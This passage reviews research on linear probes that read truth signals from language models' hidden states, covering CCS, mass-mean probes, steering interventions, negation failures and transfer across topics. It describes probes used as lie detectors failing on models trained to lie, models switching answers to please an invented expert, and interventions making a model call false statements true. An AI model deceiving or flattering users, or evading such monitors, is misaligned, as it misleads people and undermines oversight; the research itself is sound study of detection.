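The proof shows that such probes exist, but training might never find them, and a linear probe might not be able to compute them. So the researchers ran experiments, several on Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion weights. In one, the task was to classify film reviews as positive or negative, and the researchers added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. Accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, and many of the CCS probes instead perfectly separated the prompts ending in "Banana" from those ending in "Shed".

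A more realistic version added the opinion of Alice, a character described in the prompt as an expert. The probes then predicted Alice's opinion rather than the tone of the review. In a third version, the prompt described Alice as always giving wrong answers about companies because she dislikes capitalism. Almost half of the CCS probes gave Alice's wrong answers about companies and right answers about everything else, although the probes differed only in their random starting weights.

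Farquhar and colleagues admit that the probes may not have detected Alice's opinion itself. When her opinion was explicit, a probe could succeed by detecting whether the word "positive" or "negative" at the end of the prompt matched the one she had used.

The researchers doubt that stricter logical tests could fix CCS, because a model may also represent the beliefs of the people whose text it predicts, and a conspiracy theorist's beliefs can satisfy the same rules of consistency as the truth. They also found that CCS mostly agreed with a standard statistical method that ignores consistency and finds the direction in which the pairs differ most. The pairing of answers may therefore explain most of CCS's performance. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024), a later attempt to repair CCS, acknowledges that the most prominent difference left after step 3 may not be knowledge.

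### Comparing averages

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, returned to labelled statements but used a simpler calculation. They averaged the hidden states of the true statements, averaged those of the false ones, and subtracted:

θ = μ(true) − μ(false)

The truth direction θ runs from the average hidden state of false statements to the average hidden state of true ones, and a new statement with hidden state h gets the score θ · h. Marks and Tegmark call this a mass-mean probe.

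The usual alternative, logistic regression, adjusts the weights of a linear probe until it separates the training examples as well as possible, but the resulting direction can be misleading. Suppose truth runs east in the space of hidden states and an unrelated feature runs north-east. Logistic regression will tilt the probe's direction towards the south-east to cancel the unrelated feature, so the probe classifies well but no longer points in the direction of truth.

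The researchers used short, uncontroversial statements in fixed patterns, including the following:

- "The city of [city] is in [country]", with and without "not"
- "The Spanish word [word] means [English word]", with and without "not"
- "[Number] is larger than [number]" and "[Number] is smaller than [number]"
- Pairs of statements about cities joined by "and" or "or"

Researchers used three sizes of Llama 2 to test probes on kinds of statements they had not been trained on. In the two larger models, with 13 and 70 billion weights, probes trained only on number comparisons correctly classified more than 95% of statements about Spanish translations as true or false. The two sets of statements have little in common except that some in each are true. In the smallest model, with 7 billion weights, the hidden states of the number statements grouped by surface features, such as whether the statement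 contained the word "eighty".

To check that the probes were not just detecting probable text, Marks and Tegmark trained other probes on text unrelated to facts that ended in either a likely or an unlikely word. These probes worked on the Spanish translations, where the true statements were also the more probable ones (a correlation of 0.95). They did worse than guessing on sets where the more probable statements were often false. After "The city of Paris is not in", for example, the model's most probable country is France, which makes the statement false.

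### Making a model call a false statement true

Marks and Tegmark also wanted to know whether the direction affects what the model writes, so they first looked for the hidden states that influence its answer. They gave the model two labelled examples followed by "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:", then replaced individual hidden states with those from the same prompt about Toronto. Replacements in three places moved the answer towards "TRUE": at the city's name, at the end of the statement, and at the end of the prompt, where the model predicts the next word. The end of the statement seemed the best place to look for a representation of whether the whole statement was true.

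They then added θ to the middle group for false statements, subtracted it for true ones, and measured how far the model's answer moved. For false statements, the measure is

effect = (gap after − gap before) / (gap for true statements − gap before)

where the gap is P("TRUE") − P("FALSE"). An effect of 0 means that nothing changed. An effect of 1 means that the model called false statements true as confidently as it does real truths. If the gap were −0.6 for false statements and +0.6 for true ones, an effect of 0.85 would raise the gap for false statements to +0.42.

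The table gives the effects on Spanish translations. The directions came from other data, either statements about cities with their negations or the likely and unlikely text.

| Direction from | Method | 13B: false to true | 13B: true to false | 70B: false to true | 70B: true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | Difference of means | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Cities | Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
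| Cities | CCS | 0.31 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.96 |
| Likely text | Difference of means | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

A direction learned from sentences about cities could therefore reverse the model's judgment of Spanish vocabulary. But in the last row, a direction learned from likely and unlikely text also had a large effect, especially in the smaller model, even though it identified truth poorly elsewhere. This may be partly because true translations are nearly always the probable ones. Marks and Tegmark also acknowledge that their statements are too uncontroversial to separate truth from related properties such as being commonly believed.

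### Steering a model towards true answers

Li, Patel and colleagues used the same idea to improve a model's answers in *Inference-Time Intervention* (2023). They took the 817 questions in TruthfulQA, each with several true and false answers, and ran every question through the model with each of its answers. They then trained a separate linear probe on the output of each attention head to tell the true answers from the false ones. Many probes did no better than chance, but the best was 83.3% accurate.

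They then selected the heads with the most accurate probes and changed their output every time the model produced a token:

new output = old output + α × s × θ

For each head, θ is the direction from the average for false answers to the average for true ones, and s is the standard deviation of the head's output along that direction. The researchers settled on 48 heads and set α, the constant that controls the strength, to 15.

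The table shows the results for two early chat models built on Meta's LLaMA. "Informative" answers say something relevant, unlike "I have no comment". The third column is the truthful score multiplied by the informative score. In the multiple-choice test, a model scores a point if it gives a true answer a higher probability than all the false ones.

| Model | Truthful | Truthful × informative | Multiple choice |
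|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 32.7% → 66.6% | 32.5% → 65.1% | 27.8% → 31.9% |
| Vicuna | 55.6% → 88.6% | 51.5% → 74.0% | 33.3% → 38.9% |

In tests on LLaMA 7B, the choice of direction affected how much the combined score improved. The score rose from 30.5% to 42.3% with the difference of means, but only to 33.4% with a direction found by CCS and 31.2% with random directions.

It is less clear that the direction represents truth. Pushing LLaMA harder along it made the model reply "I have no comment" more often, and Vicuna's share of informative answers, judging from its figures, fell from about 93% to 84%. The multiple-choice scores rose by only four to six points, so the intervention changed what the models wrote much more than which answers they ranked highest. The direction may partly encode a cautious style that does well on questions about myths. On three other tests, LLaMA gained between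 1.5 and 4.7 points. Showing LLaMA example questions with true answers worked about as well as the intervention when both used the same small share of TruthfulQA. The examples raised its truthful answers from 31.6% to 49.5%, and the intervention raised them to 49.1%.

### The word "not"

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) tested the first two methods on a larger model, LLaMA 30B, in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, the year before they published their four requirements for a truth representation. Their rebuilt versions of Azaria and Mitchell's probes classified 81% to 83% of plain science statements correctly. When they inserted negations, so that "The earth orbits the sun" became "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", accuracy fell to between 37% and 41%, which is worse than guessing. Adding the plain science statements and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data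 raised accuracy only to between 53% and 60%.

CCS did no better on simple statements paired with their negations. Its accuracy ranged from 50% to 57%, although its loss was close to zero. At one layer, the probe gave plain statements an average probability of 0.99 and negated ones 0.01. It had learned to detect the word "not", which step 3 of the method should have prevented.

Marks and Tegmark suggest that a probe trained on plain statements, such as "Paris is in France", might be detecting the model's representation of how closely two things are associated, instead of truth. Close association is correlated with truth in plain statements. But "Paris is not in France" is false, even though Paris and France are just as closely associated.

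Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, turned this kind of explanation into a geometric account with two directions. They approximate the hidden state of a statement as

h ≈ μ + τ t_G + τ p t_P

where μ is the average for statements of that kind, τ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is +1 for a plain statement and −1 for a negated one. The general truth direction, t_G, points from false to true in both kinds of statement. The polarity-sensitive direction, t_P, points from false to true in plain statements but from true to false in negated ones.

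Suppose each hidden state had only two numbers, with μ = (0, 0), t_G = (1, 0) and t_P = (0, 2). A difference-of-means probe trained on the two plain statements below would find the direction (1, 2), up to scale. The fourth column gives the probe's scores, and the last column gives the scores along t_G.

| Statement | Truth | Hidden state | Score along (1, 2) | Score along (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
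| Paris is in France | true | (1, 2) | 5 | 1 |
| Paris is in Japan | false | (−1, −2) | −5 | −1 |
| Paris is not in Japan | true | (1, −2) | −3 | 1 |
| Paris is not in France | false | (−1, 2) | 3 | −1 |

The probe trained on plain statements gets both negated statements wrong. Training on all four statements fixes this, because the second number averages to zero among the true statements and among the false ones. Only the first number then separates true from false, so the probe finds (1, 0).

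The result depends on the relative lengths of the two directions. If t_P were (0, 1), the plain probe would give both negated statements a score of zero and could not tell them apart. If t_P were shorter still, the probe would classify both correctly. This fits a pattern that Marks and Tegmark observed in the 13-billion-weight Llama 2. In its early layers, the direction separating true from false statements about cities was opposite to the direction for their negations. The two directions were at right angles in later layers and aligned in still later ones.

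The formula may also explain why 550 negated statements helped Levinstein and Herrmann's probes so little. The training data also contained about 16,000 plain statements, so only 3% of it was negated. In the example above, that mixture would shift the direction only from (1, 2) to about (1, 1.9). Their probes were not linear, though, so the comparison is only approximate.

### How far two directions go

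Bürger and colleagues estimated the two directions from equal numbers of plain and negated statements, mainly in a chat version of Llama 3 8B, and found the same pattern in three other models. On topics absent from the training data, t_G classified both kinds of statement accurately. As the formula predicts, t_P classified plain statements well but got nearly all the negated ones wrong. True and false number comparisons separated only along t_G.

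They built a classifier from t_G and a second direction that distinguishes plain statements from negated ones. It correctly classified 94% of statements on new topics, about the same as logistic regression trained on the same balanced data. It did better than logistic regression on unfamiliar material such as statements joined by "and" or "or", where it reached 75%, compared with 70% for both logistic regression and CCS.

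They also had the model play roles that tempted it to lie, such as an estate agent who must sell a house with hidden termites. One researcher sorted the replies by hand, and on the 104 clear cases the classifier was right 95% of the time, compared with 79% for logistic regression. In these scenarios, a reply is false only according to the story in the prompt, since no such house exists. The classifier was therefore detecting a conflict with the prompt rather than with facts in the weights.

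After the researchers removed both directions from the hidden states, a new probe could still separate true from false statements about cities, though it did not work on other topics. So the model also has features that correlate with truth within a single subject, and a probe trained on one subject can easily pick them up. Harder tests have since exposed other failures. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) found that probes lost much of their accuracy on models trained to lie, and *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) found that many failed when a model played a character who rejects established facts.

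### Readable information and used information

A successful probe shows that a classifier can extract information about truth from a hidden state, but not that the model uses that information. Levinstein and Herrmann compare a probe to someone who forecasts share prices by asking an uncle who is always wrong and predicting the opposite. The forecasts are accurate and depend entirely on the uncle, but he doesn't believe them and keeps buying shares based on his own predictions.

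In 2023, Harding proposed three conditions for a pattern of activity to represent something. The pattern must carry information about that thing, the system must use the pattern, and the pattern must be able to be wrong. The third condition creates a difficulty for probes trained on labels. If a model has absorbed a popular misconception, a signal for what the model takes to be true should mark the misconception as true. But training penalises the probe for doing the same, because the misconception is labelled false. Farquhar and colleagues point out that nobody has a well-defined way to label statements by what a model knows rather than by what people know.

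Interventions test whether a model uses the direction a probe finds, so they can reveal differences between probes with similar accuracy. In Marks and Tegmark's experiments, all three methods classified the Spanish translations about equally well. But in the 13-billion-weight model, intervening along the difference-of-means direction had an effect of 0.85 on false statements, compared with only 0.33 for the logistic regression direction.

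However, their experiment asked the model to label statements as true or false, and a model might use a truth signal for that task but not when it writes ordinary text. Ravfogel and colleagues tested a task closer to ordinary writing. Their push changed how Llama 3 8B completed sentences about the languages people speak.

Li and colleagues moved the output of each selected head by 15 standard deviations, far outside its normal range. The improvement in the answers shows that the direction can affect what the model writes, but the much smaller differences that arise in normal use may have little effect. Replacing the Chicago states with the Toronto ones avoids this problem because the model produced both sets itself. But the replacement states also carry every other difference between the two sentences, so the experiment cannot show that the difference in truth changed the answer.

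## Whether the truth signal holds across topics, wordings and models

If a model has one truth direction for every subject, researchers could train a probe on facts they can check and then use it to assess claims they can't check. Bürger and colleagues called truth "universal" in their paper's title because the direction they found worked on new topics and on negated statements. Two other studies soon cast doubt on the claim that truth directions are universal.

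### Probes on answers the model wrote

Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, trained probes to predict whether a model's own answer to a question was right. They used four open models with 7 or 8 billion weights and ten sets of questions, including trivia, mathematics, film reviews and tests of common sense. The probes' performance depended heavily on which token they read. In a sentence about Connecticut's capital, for example, the signal peaks at the name "Hartford" and is weaker at the end of the answer. For a chat version of Mistral 7B on trivia questions, the AUROC was 0.71 at the last token of the answer and 0.85 at the name. The best measure based on output probabilities reached 0.75.

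Orgad and colleagues then tested each probe on the other nine sets. Most scored above 0.5, but a probe that ranked right and wrong answers backwards also counted as a success. On a new set, the probes rarely beat the model's output probabilities, which can be used without training a probe. The probes transferred well mainly between tasks that call for similar skills, such as two sets of factual questions or two tests of common sense. The researchers concluded that models encode "multiple, distinct notions of truth".

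A probe that has the same AUROC as the model's output probabilities may still be detecting something else, because two methods can have the same AUROC and make different mistakes. But the comparison suggests that the transfer reported earlier was partly due to the model's confidence.

Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues (2025), in *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?*, repeated Azaria and Mitchell's experiment on the same two models and got nearly the same results. Many of the original false statements were absurd, such as one about zebras flying, so they then made the test harder by using each model's own probabilities to choose plausible false statements. They also left out facts that the model seemed not to have learned. With Llama 2 7B, probes trained on the original statements classified 74% of the new ones correctly, compared with 83% of the original ones.

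The probes did much worse on answers the models had written themselves. Servedio and colleagues asked each trivia question ten times and kept those the model got right about half the time. Even probes trained on such answers averaged only 56% to 59% accuracy on questions from a different quiz website.

This is much weaker than the result for "Hartford", partly because Servedio and colleagues chose questions with about as many right answers as wrong ones. Ordinary question sets mix easy and hard questions, so a probe can predict many errors from the question alone. Orgad and colleagues' trivia probe reached 0.76 at the end of the question, before the model had written anything. Servedio and colleagues' selection removed most of that clue. They also read the last token, where the signal is weaker. Orgad and colleagues' probes could still tell apart different answers to the same question, however.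 Using a probe to choose among 30 answers raised accuracy by 30 to 40 points on some types of question where the model had no preference for the right answer.

The signal may also have different sources for different questions. *Two Pathways to Truthfulness* (2026) reports that when a model has the relevant knowledge, usually about well-known names, the signal depends on information passing from the question to the answer, and when it lacks that knowledge, the signal comes from patterns within the answer. A probe trained mostly on questions about famous people might therefore fail on questions about obscure ones, even though the topic is the same.

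### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lie

A model may have a general truth direction even if a probe fails to transfer, since the probe may have found a narrower one. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) makes this argument and tests it on five kinds of truth.

| Kind | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| Definitional | A triangle has three sides | A triangle has four sides |
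| Empirical | Humans have 23 pairs of chromosomes | Humans have 24 pairs |
| Logical | 99 < 100 | 99 < 90 |
| Fictional | Peter Pan can fly | Peter Pan cannot fly |
| Ethical | Telling a jury the truth is not wrong | Telling a jury the truth is wrong |

In the chat version of Llama 3.3 70B, a probe trained on any one kind of statement also worked well on the other four. For example, a probe trained on definitions reached an AUROC of 0.99 on empirical facts. Probes transferred between statements about Peter Pan and statements about human chromosomes, so whatever they detect is not limited to the real world.

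The same probes failed on answers that the model had changed to please the user. Ying and colleagues asked the model multiple-choice science questions, then asked again with a message from an invented expert, such as a physics professor, who suggested a different answer. The model switched to the expert's answer in 8.5% of cases. The researchers counted these switches as lies and paired each with a case in which the expert had suggested the model's original answer. Probes trained on the five kinds of truth separated the two groups with an AUROC of only about 0.55.

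But some of these answers may not have been lies. A professor's opinion is evidence, and the model switched to the professor's answer more often when it had been less confident in its own. If it had come to represent the professor's answer as more likely to be true, a good truth probe should not flag that answer as false.

In another set, the prompt told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person. Ying and colleagues counted true statements as the lies, because the user had asked for false ones. A probe that followed literal truth perfectly would score near 0, and one that followed whether the model was doing as asked would score near 1. The probes trained on the five kinds again scored about 0.55, so they followed neither closely. A probe trained on the pretence set scored 0.28 on the ordinary statements. Reversing its outputs would give 0.72, so it had partly learned literal truth with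 the labels swapped.

A probe trained on all the sets together did well on each one, which Ying and colleagues take as proof that general truth directions exist. It is unclear what this probe detects. It has to rank true statements above false ones in the ordinary sets and below them in the pretence set, so it isn't simply detecting true statements. It also can't simply be detecting whether the model goes along with the user, because in the expert set the model agrees with the expert in both the honest cases and the lies.

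### When two directions are alike

Researchers have also compared the directions themselves. In 2025, Azizian and colleagues found that truth directions from different tasks were almost at right angles, which seems to favour separate notions of truth. Ying and colleagues found near-right angles too, even between kinds of truth whose probes transferred almost perfectly. They argue that the usual measure, cosine similarity, is misleading because it counts every dimension of the hidden state equally. The 70B model's hidden states have 8,192 dimensions, but the test statements vary along fewer than 100 of them to any real extent. They therefore used a weighted version:

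weighted similarity = aᵀΣb / √(aᵀΣa × bᵀΣb)

Here a and b are the directions of the two probes, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the test statements' hidden states, which describes how much they vary along each direction. Without Σ, the formula is the ordinary cosine.

Suppose hidden states have two numbers that vary independently, the first with a variance of 100 and the second with a variance of 1. One probe has the direction (1, 3) and another has (1, −3). Their ordinary cosine is (1 − 9)/10 = −0.8, so they look almost opposite. Their weighted similarity is (100 − 9)/(100 + 9), or about 0.83, because both probes give the same weight to the first number, which varies much more.

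Across pairs of sets, the weighted similarity predicted how well a probe would transfer with an R² of 0.98, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.56 for the ordinary cosine. This is partly to be expected, because the weighted similarity is mathematically the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test statements. One of the two is the test set's own probe, which is nearly always right, so another probe whose scores closely track it will usually be right too. Still, the result means that right angles between probes are poor evidence for separate notions of truth.

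### General and specific directions

Ying and colleagues looked for directions of different breadth by removing information in stages:

1. They trained a probe on all the sets together, removed its direction from every hidden state, and repeated this until they had five general directions.
2. They did the same for smaller groups of sets, such as definitions, empirical facts and fiction.
3. They trained probes on each set separately, using what was left.

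The first general direction's accuracy ranged from 85% on logic statements to 100% on a test in which the model lies about insider trading. The directions from the last stage were accurate on their own set but close to chance on the rest. These results suggest that a model has truth directions of varying breadth, and that a probe trained on one subject picks up a mixture of them.

The specific directions also had a better effect on the model's answers. For about 1,000 factual questions, the researchers compared the probability that Llama 3.1 8B gave the right answer with the probability of a wrong answer of the same type, such as another person's name. Pushing the model along a specific direction raised the logarithm of the ratio between the two by 0.05 on average, which makes the ratio about 5% higher. A general direction lowered the logarithm by 0.07. Ying and colleagues suggest that general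 directions may be good for monitoring a model but not for steering it. However, these effects are small, and the comparison put the general direction at a disadvantage because it had to fit the expert set as well as the facts. The direction specific to the expert set lowered the logarithm even more.

Chat training seems to change this arrangement. Probes trained on four of the kinds (without ethics) scored 0.74 on the expert set in the pretrained-only versions of Llama 70B and 8B, but 0.62 and 0.59 in the chat versions. Chat training may therefore move a model's internal representations of answers that please the user away from those of other falsehoods, which Ying and colleagues think could help explain why chat models flatter people more. In two Qwen models, however, the change appeared only when the researchers restricted the probe's weights more tightly.

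### Earlier layers, harder statements and instructions

In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes at every layer, mainly in the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers. Probes trained on plain statements about cities classified similar statements almost perfectly from layer 4 onwards. But from layer 4 to layer 10 they got the negated versions almost exactly backwards, with an AUROC near 0, before performance recovered in the middle layers.

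Bürger and colleagues' two directions fit this pattern. At layer 7, the polarity-sensitive direction, which reverses when a sentence contains "not", accounted for about 38% of the variation related to truth, and the general direction for about 10%. At layer 12, the layer Bürger and colleagues had studied, each accounted for about 33%, and by layer 16 the general direction accounted for more. Poulis and colleagues therefore see the two directions as a stage in the model's processing. If so, some previous failures with negation may have come from reading the hidden states at too early a layer.

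Other failures did not go away in later layers. Poulis and colleagues made statements harder to check without using more obscure facts:

| Task | Example |
|---|---|
| One fact | The city of Paris is in France |
| Two facts | Paris is in France and Dortmund is in Germany |
| Two-city list | Exactly 2 of these cities are in France: Paris, Marseille |
| Five-city list | Exactly 2 of these cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund |
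| One operation | 37 + 15 = 52 |
| Three operations | (37 + 15)/(12 − 8) = 13 |

A model can check the two-city list by confirming that both cities are in France, without counting. Probes trained and tested on such lists were almost perfect. With three or more cities, the AUROC fell to about 0.8, even for probes trained on lists of the same length. A probe trained on two-city lists scored 0.57 on five-city lists. For arithmetic, a probe trained on sums with two operations scored below 0.65 on sums with three.

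The study did not check whether the models could solve these problems. If a model hasn't computed the sum by the end of the line, it has no result to compare with 13, and there may be no truth signal. This can't fully explain the result on the five-city lists, since a probe trained on them reached 0.82. The model's hidden states therefore carried information about whether the count was right, but the two-city probe did not detect it.

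Wording also mattered. When Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before a statement and "Answer:" after it, the truth directions for simple facts became nearly perpendicular to the original ones. The ordinary cosine they used may exaggerate the change, but the original probes also did worse at some layers. When they left out "Answer:", the directions were again close to the originals. Perhaps the model is already computing its answer by the time it reaches that word, and the probe detects that answer. Adding the question also helped some probes transfer. Probes trained on sums with two operations averaged 0.96 on simple statements about cities when the question was included, but worked poorly without it.

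### Statements that are neither true nor false to the model

All these probes have to sort statements into two groups. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, argue that most earlier work rests on three faulty assumptions:

1. *Truth and falsehood are opposite ends of one line.* A model may have too little information to support either a statement or its denial, and a two-way probe has no place for such cases.
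2. *Human labels match what the model has learned.* "Bissau is in Congo" is false, but a model may never have encountered Bissau.
3. *The signal is at the last token.* In "The city of Riga is in Latvia", the claim is complete at "Latvia", and the signal may not carry over fully to the full stop.

They wrote statements about cities, medicines and word meanings, and added a third class of statements about things that don't exist, such as a city called Staakess in a country called Marbate. Their method first examines every token, then selects the ones that best indicate a statement's class from the part that completes the claim. It trains three linear classifiers on these tokens, one each for "true", "false" and "neither", and combines their scores into probabilities. Finally, it returns a set of labels that should include the right one with a chosen frequency, so a set containing both "true"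 and "false" marks an uncertain case.

In tests on 16 open models, the usual two-way probes often classified the invented statements as true or false with high confidence, even though they could return "neither" when confidence was low. The new method classified statements more accurately and transferred better between subjects. An ordinary three-way classifier did about as well when it read only the last token, so part of the gain came from having three classes. The new method's truth direction also influenced the models' output most, with a standardised effect of 0.44, compared with 0.41 for Bürger and colleagues' method and 0.16 for a difference of means.

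Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad also found that the "true" and "false" directions were not opposites. They concluded that models do not store truth and falsehood on a single line, but this doesn't follow. Suppose the average hidden state is (1, 0) for true statements, (−1, 0) for false ones and (0, 2) for statements about invented names. The true and false averages are then exact opposites, and the second number marks invented names. But if each direction runs from the average of the other two classes to its own class, the "true" direction is (1.5, −1) and the "false" direction is (−1.5, −1). Their cosine is −0.38, while exact opposites would have a cosine of −1.

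The third signal could well be the unfamiliar-name signal that Ferrando and colleagues found in Gemma 2, since every "neither" statement is about invented names. The method also still relies partly on the second assumption, because a statement that puts an obscure real town in the wrong country is labeled "false" whether or not the model knows the town.

### Moving the boundary

In *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) used statements of this kind to test how firmly a probe separates true statements from all others. They first trained the probe to classify only true statements as true. Then they relabelled a group of other statements as true, retrained the probe, and counted how many of the original true statements it no longer classified as true. The relabelled statements were about invented names in one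 version and came from fiction in another, such as the statement that Bikini Bottom, the home of SpongeBob SquarePants, is in the Pacific Ocean.

The boundary hardly moved. Across 21 open models, the median share of truths that the probe stopped accepting was below 2% for cities, 4% for medicines and 8% for word meanings. Dies and colleagues also put 100 of the relabelled statements in a prompt and asked the model itself whether a real truth was true, false or neither. This had a much larger effect:

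| Statements in the prompt | Cities: truths no longer accepted | Word meanings: truths no longer accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Invented names, resembling real ones | 51% | 49% |
| Invented names, resembling fictional ones | 53% | 67% |
| Fiction | 27% | 34% |
| Fiction, only what is true in the story | 17% | 29% |

Dies and colleagues conclude that unfamiliar material makes a model's judgments less stable than familiar fiction does. But relabelling changes the probe without changing the hidden states of the real truths, whereas a prompt changes the hidden states themselves. A stable boundary after relabelling therefore does not show that the truth signal would remain stable with 100 unfamiliar statements in the prompt. In 2025, Schouten and colleagues found that adding a premise before a statement can change how a truth probe classifies it. The model may also have answered "neither" more often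 simply because the prompt was full of unfamiliar names.

### One notion of truth or several?

A probe that works on every subject in its training data cannot settle whether a model has many separate notions of truth or a general one that probes miss because their training data is too narrow. If the first number in a hidden state marked truth about cities and the second independently marked truth about sums, a probe trained on both subjects could use both numbers and work on each without finding a general notion of truth.

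| Statement | Hidden state | City probe (1, 0) | Joint probe (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| True, about a city | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| False, about a city | (−1, 0) | −1 | −1 |
| True, about a sum | (0, 1) | 0 | 1 |
| False, about a sum | (0, −1) | 0 | −1 |

The joint probe classifies all four correctly even though the model has no general representation of truth. Ying and colleagues acknowledge that their general directions might be mixtures of this kind, which would also explain why steering the model with them works poorly.

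A better test is to try a probe on a kind of statement that was not in its training data. The joint probe in the example above would fail on a third subject that had its own number, but real probes often work on new subjects. Ying and colleagues' single-subject probes transferred between definitions, facts, logic, fiction and ethics, which would be very unlikely if each subject had an unrelated signal. Ying and colleagues also cite a 2024 study by Junteng Liu and colleagues, in which probes trained on one dataset lost about 25% of their accuracy on new data, but probes trained on more than 40 transferred reliably.

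For short statements that a model can check by recalling a fact or applying a simple rule, the evidence favours a largely shared signal that narrow training data can miss. The evidence is weaker for counting, longer sums and answers changed to please someone. Failures in those cases could mean that the model has other notions of truth, had not finished the calculation, or had changed its answer for good reason. The idea of a spectrum is hard to refute because it fits any of these explanations.

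The weighted similarity predicts whether a probe will transfer to a new kind of claim, but computing it requires training a second probe on labelled examples of that kind. People therefore can't use it for claims that nobody can check, because they have no way to label the examples.

### Which models researchers have tested

Most of these results come from small models. Servedio and colleagues used models with about 7 billion weights, Poulis and colleagues used 2 to 9 billion, and Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad used roughly 3 to 14 billion. Ying and colleagues went up to 70 billion, but ran their steering test only on the 8B model. Size mattered in Marks and Tegmark's tests of Llama 2, so some of the failures might disappear in bigger models.

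Outside researchers cannot check whether the truth signal holds in the largest commercial models, because the companies do not release the weights or hidden states. The developers can examine these models, as Anthropic did with Claude 3.5 Haiku.

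## Whether the signal tracks truth, recall or agreement with the training data

A probe can separate a model's right answers from its wrong ones without detecting truth, because right answers share other properties. The model has usually recalled them instead of guessing, the questions tend to be easy, and the training text mostly agrees with them. To find out which property a probe detects, researchers have looked for cases where a false answer has one of these other properties or a true answer lacks it.

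### Errors that look like recall

If a model has to complete "Brenda Johnston was born in the city of" and has learned nothing about her, it may guess "Portland". It may also complete "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago", because so much text links him with Chicago, although he was born in Honolulu. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, use these examples to argue that hidden states mainly show whether a model is recalling something about the subject. If so, a probe should catch "Portland" and miss "Chicago". (Their example of a correct answer, that Obama studied in Chicago, is itself wrong. He taught there.)

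One study had two open models, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, complete 12,293 unfinished sentences made from facts in Wikidata, a public database. The researchers sorted the wrong completions by blocking attention to the subject's name and measuring how much the model's predictions changed. They called an error "associated" if the change was larger than the average for correct answers, since the model had relied heavily on the name, and "unassociated" otherwise. Llama gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated ones.

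The table gives the AUROC for separating Llama's correct answers from each kind of error.

| Signal | Associated errors | Unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden state at the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Hidden state at the subject's name | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Attention to the subject's name | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Wikipedia page views of the subject | 0.48 | 0.87 |

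Page views require no access to the model, yet they detected unassociated errors nearly as well as the probes did. A high AUROC on a mixed set of questions may therefore reflect little more than the model being right more often about famous people. Associated errors are also most common where popularity is least useful, making up 14% of answers about the most viewed subjects and 1% of answers about the least viewed.

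Fine-tuning had the same problem. After the researchers trained Llama to decline questions that had produced unassociated errors, it declined 82% of new questions of that kind, but only 28% of those that had produced associated errors. It also declined 29.5% of the questions it had answered correctly. When they trained it on associated errors instead, it declined only 33% of new questions that had produced such errors.

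The sorting rule creates some of the resemblance between associated errors and correct recall, because it counts an error as associated only if the error depends on the subject's name even more than the average correct answer does. Cheang and colleagues acknowledge this for their results on attention, but they found the same resemblance when they corrupted hidden states directly. An AUROC of 0.69 is poor but better than guessing, so the probes detected something besides recall.

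The probes also seem to have been applied at the end of the prompt, before the model had written "Chicago". At that point a probe can only predict whether the answer will be right. The model might still represent the finished sentence "Barack Obama was born in the city of Chicago" as false, and Orgad and colleagues found the signal strongest at the answer itself. So the study gives good reason to distrust probes that predict errors in advance, but it is weaker evidence about probes applied to complete statements.

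### Questions that most models get wrong

Some questions are hard for every model. If a probe detects only that a question is hard, it should work just as well if it reads a different model's hidden states. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, tested this with Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on three sets of factual questions and two of mathematics problems. They trained probes to predict whether one of the models, the target, would answer a question correctly. Some probes read the target's hidden state at the end of the question, and others read another model's.

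Over all the questions, another model's hidden states usually predicted the target model's answers as well as the target's own did. Only Gemma's own hidden states had an advantage, of about 0.02 in AUROC on factual questions. They were usually also the best at predicting the other models' answers, so Gemma may simply represent questions better.

But this comparison could hide information that a model has only about itself. Any two of the models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the mathematics problems. Suppose two models answer the same 100 questions. Both are right on 50, both are wrong on 30, and each is the only one right on 10 of the remaining 20. A probe that perfectly detected whether the second model was right would also be correct about the first model on 80 questions, with an AUROC of 0.79, without using any information about the first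 model. But it would be wrong about the first model on all 20 questions that only one model got right.

Ashuach and colleagues therefore trained the probes on all the questions but tested them separately on those where the two models disagreed. The target's own hidden states predicted better on these questions for every model and every set of factual questions. The advantage in AUROC was 0.015 to 0.034, or about 5% of the remaining distance to a perfect score. It was absent in early layers and grew in later ones, as one would expect if it came from the model's attempt to retrieve the fact. There was no advantage in mathematics, probably because a problem's difficulty is mostly visible in the problem itself.

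The advantage is statistically reliable but small. Judging from the published percentages, the AUROC of a model's own probe fell from roughly 0.75 on all factual questions to between 0.5 and 0.6 where the models disagreed. These probes must therefore have mostly detected something the models shared. When the researchers reduced each question to its names and nouns, probes still predicted much of the outcome on the factual sets, which suggests that they relied heavily on how familiar the subject was.

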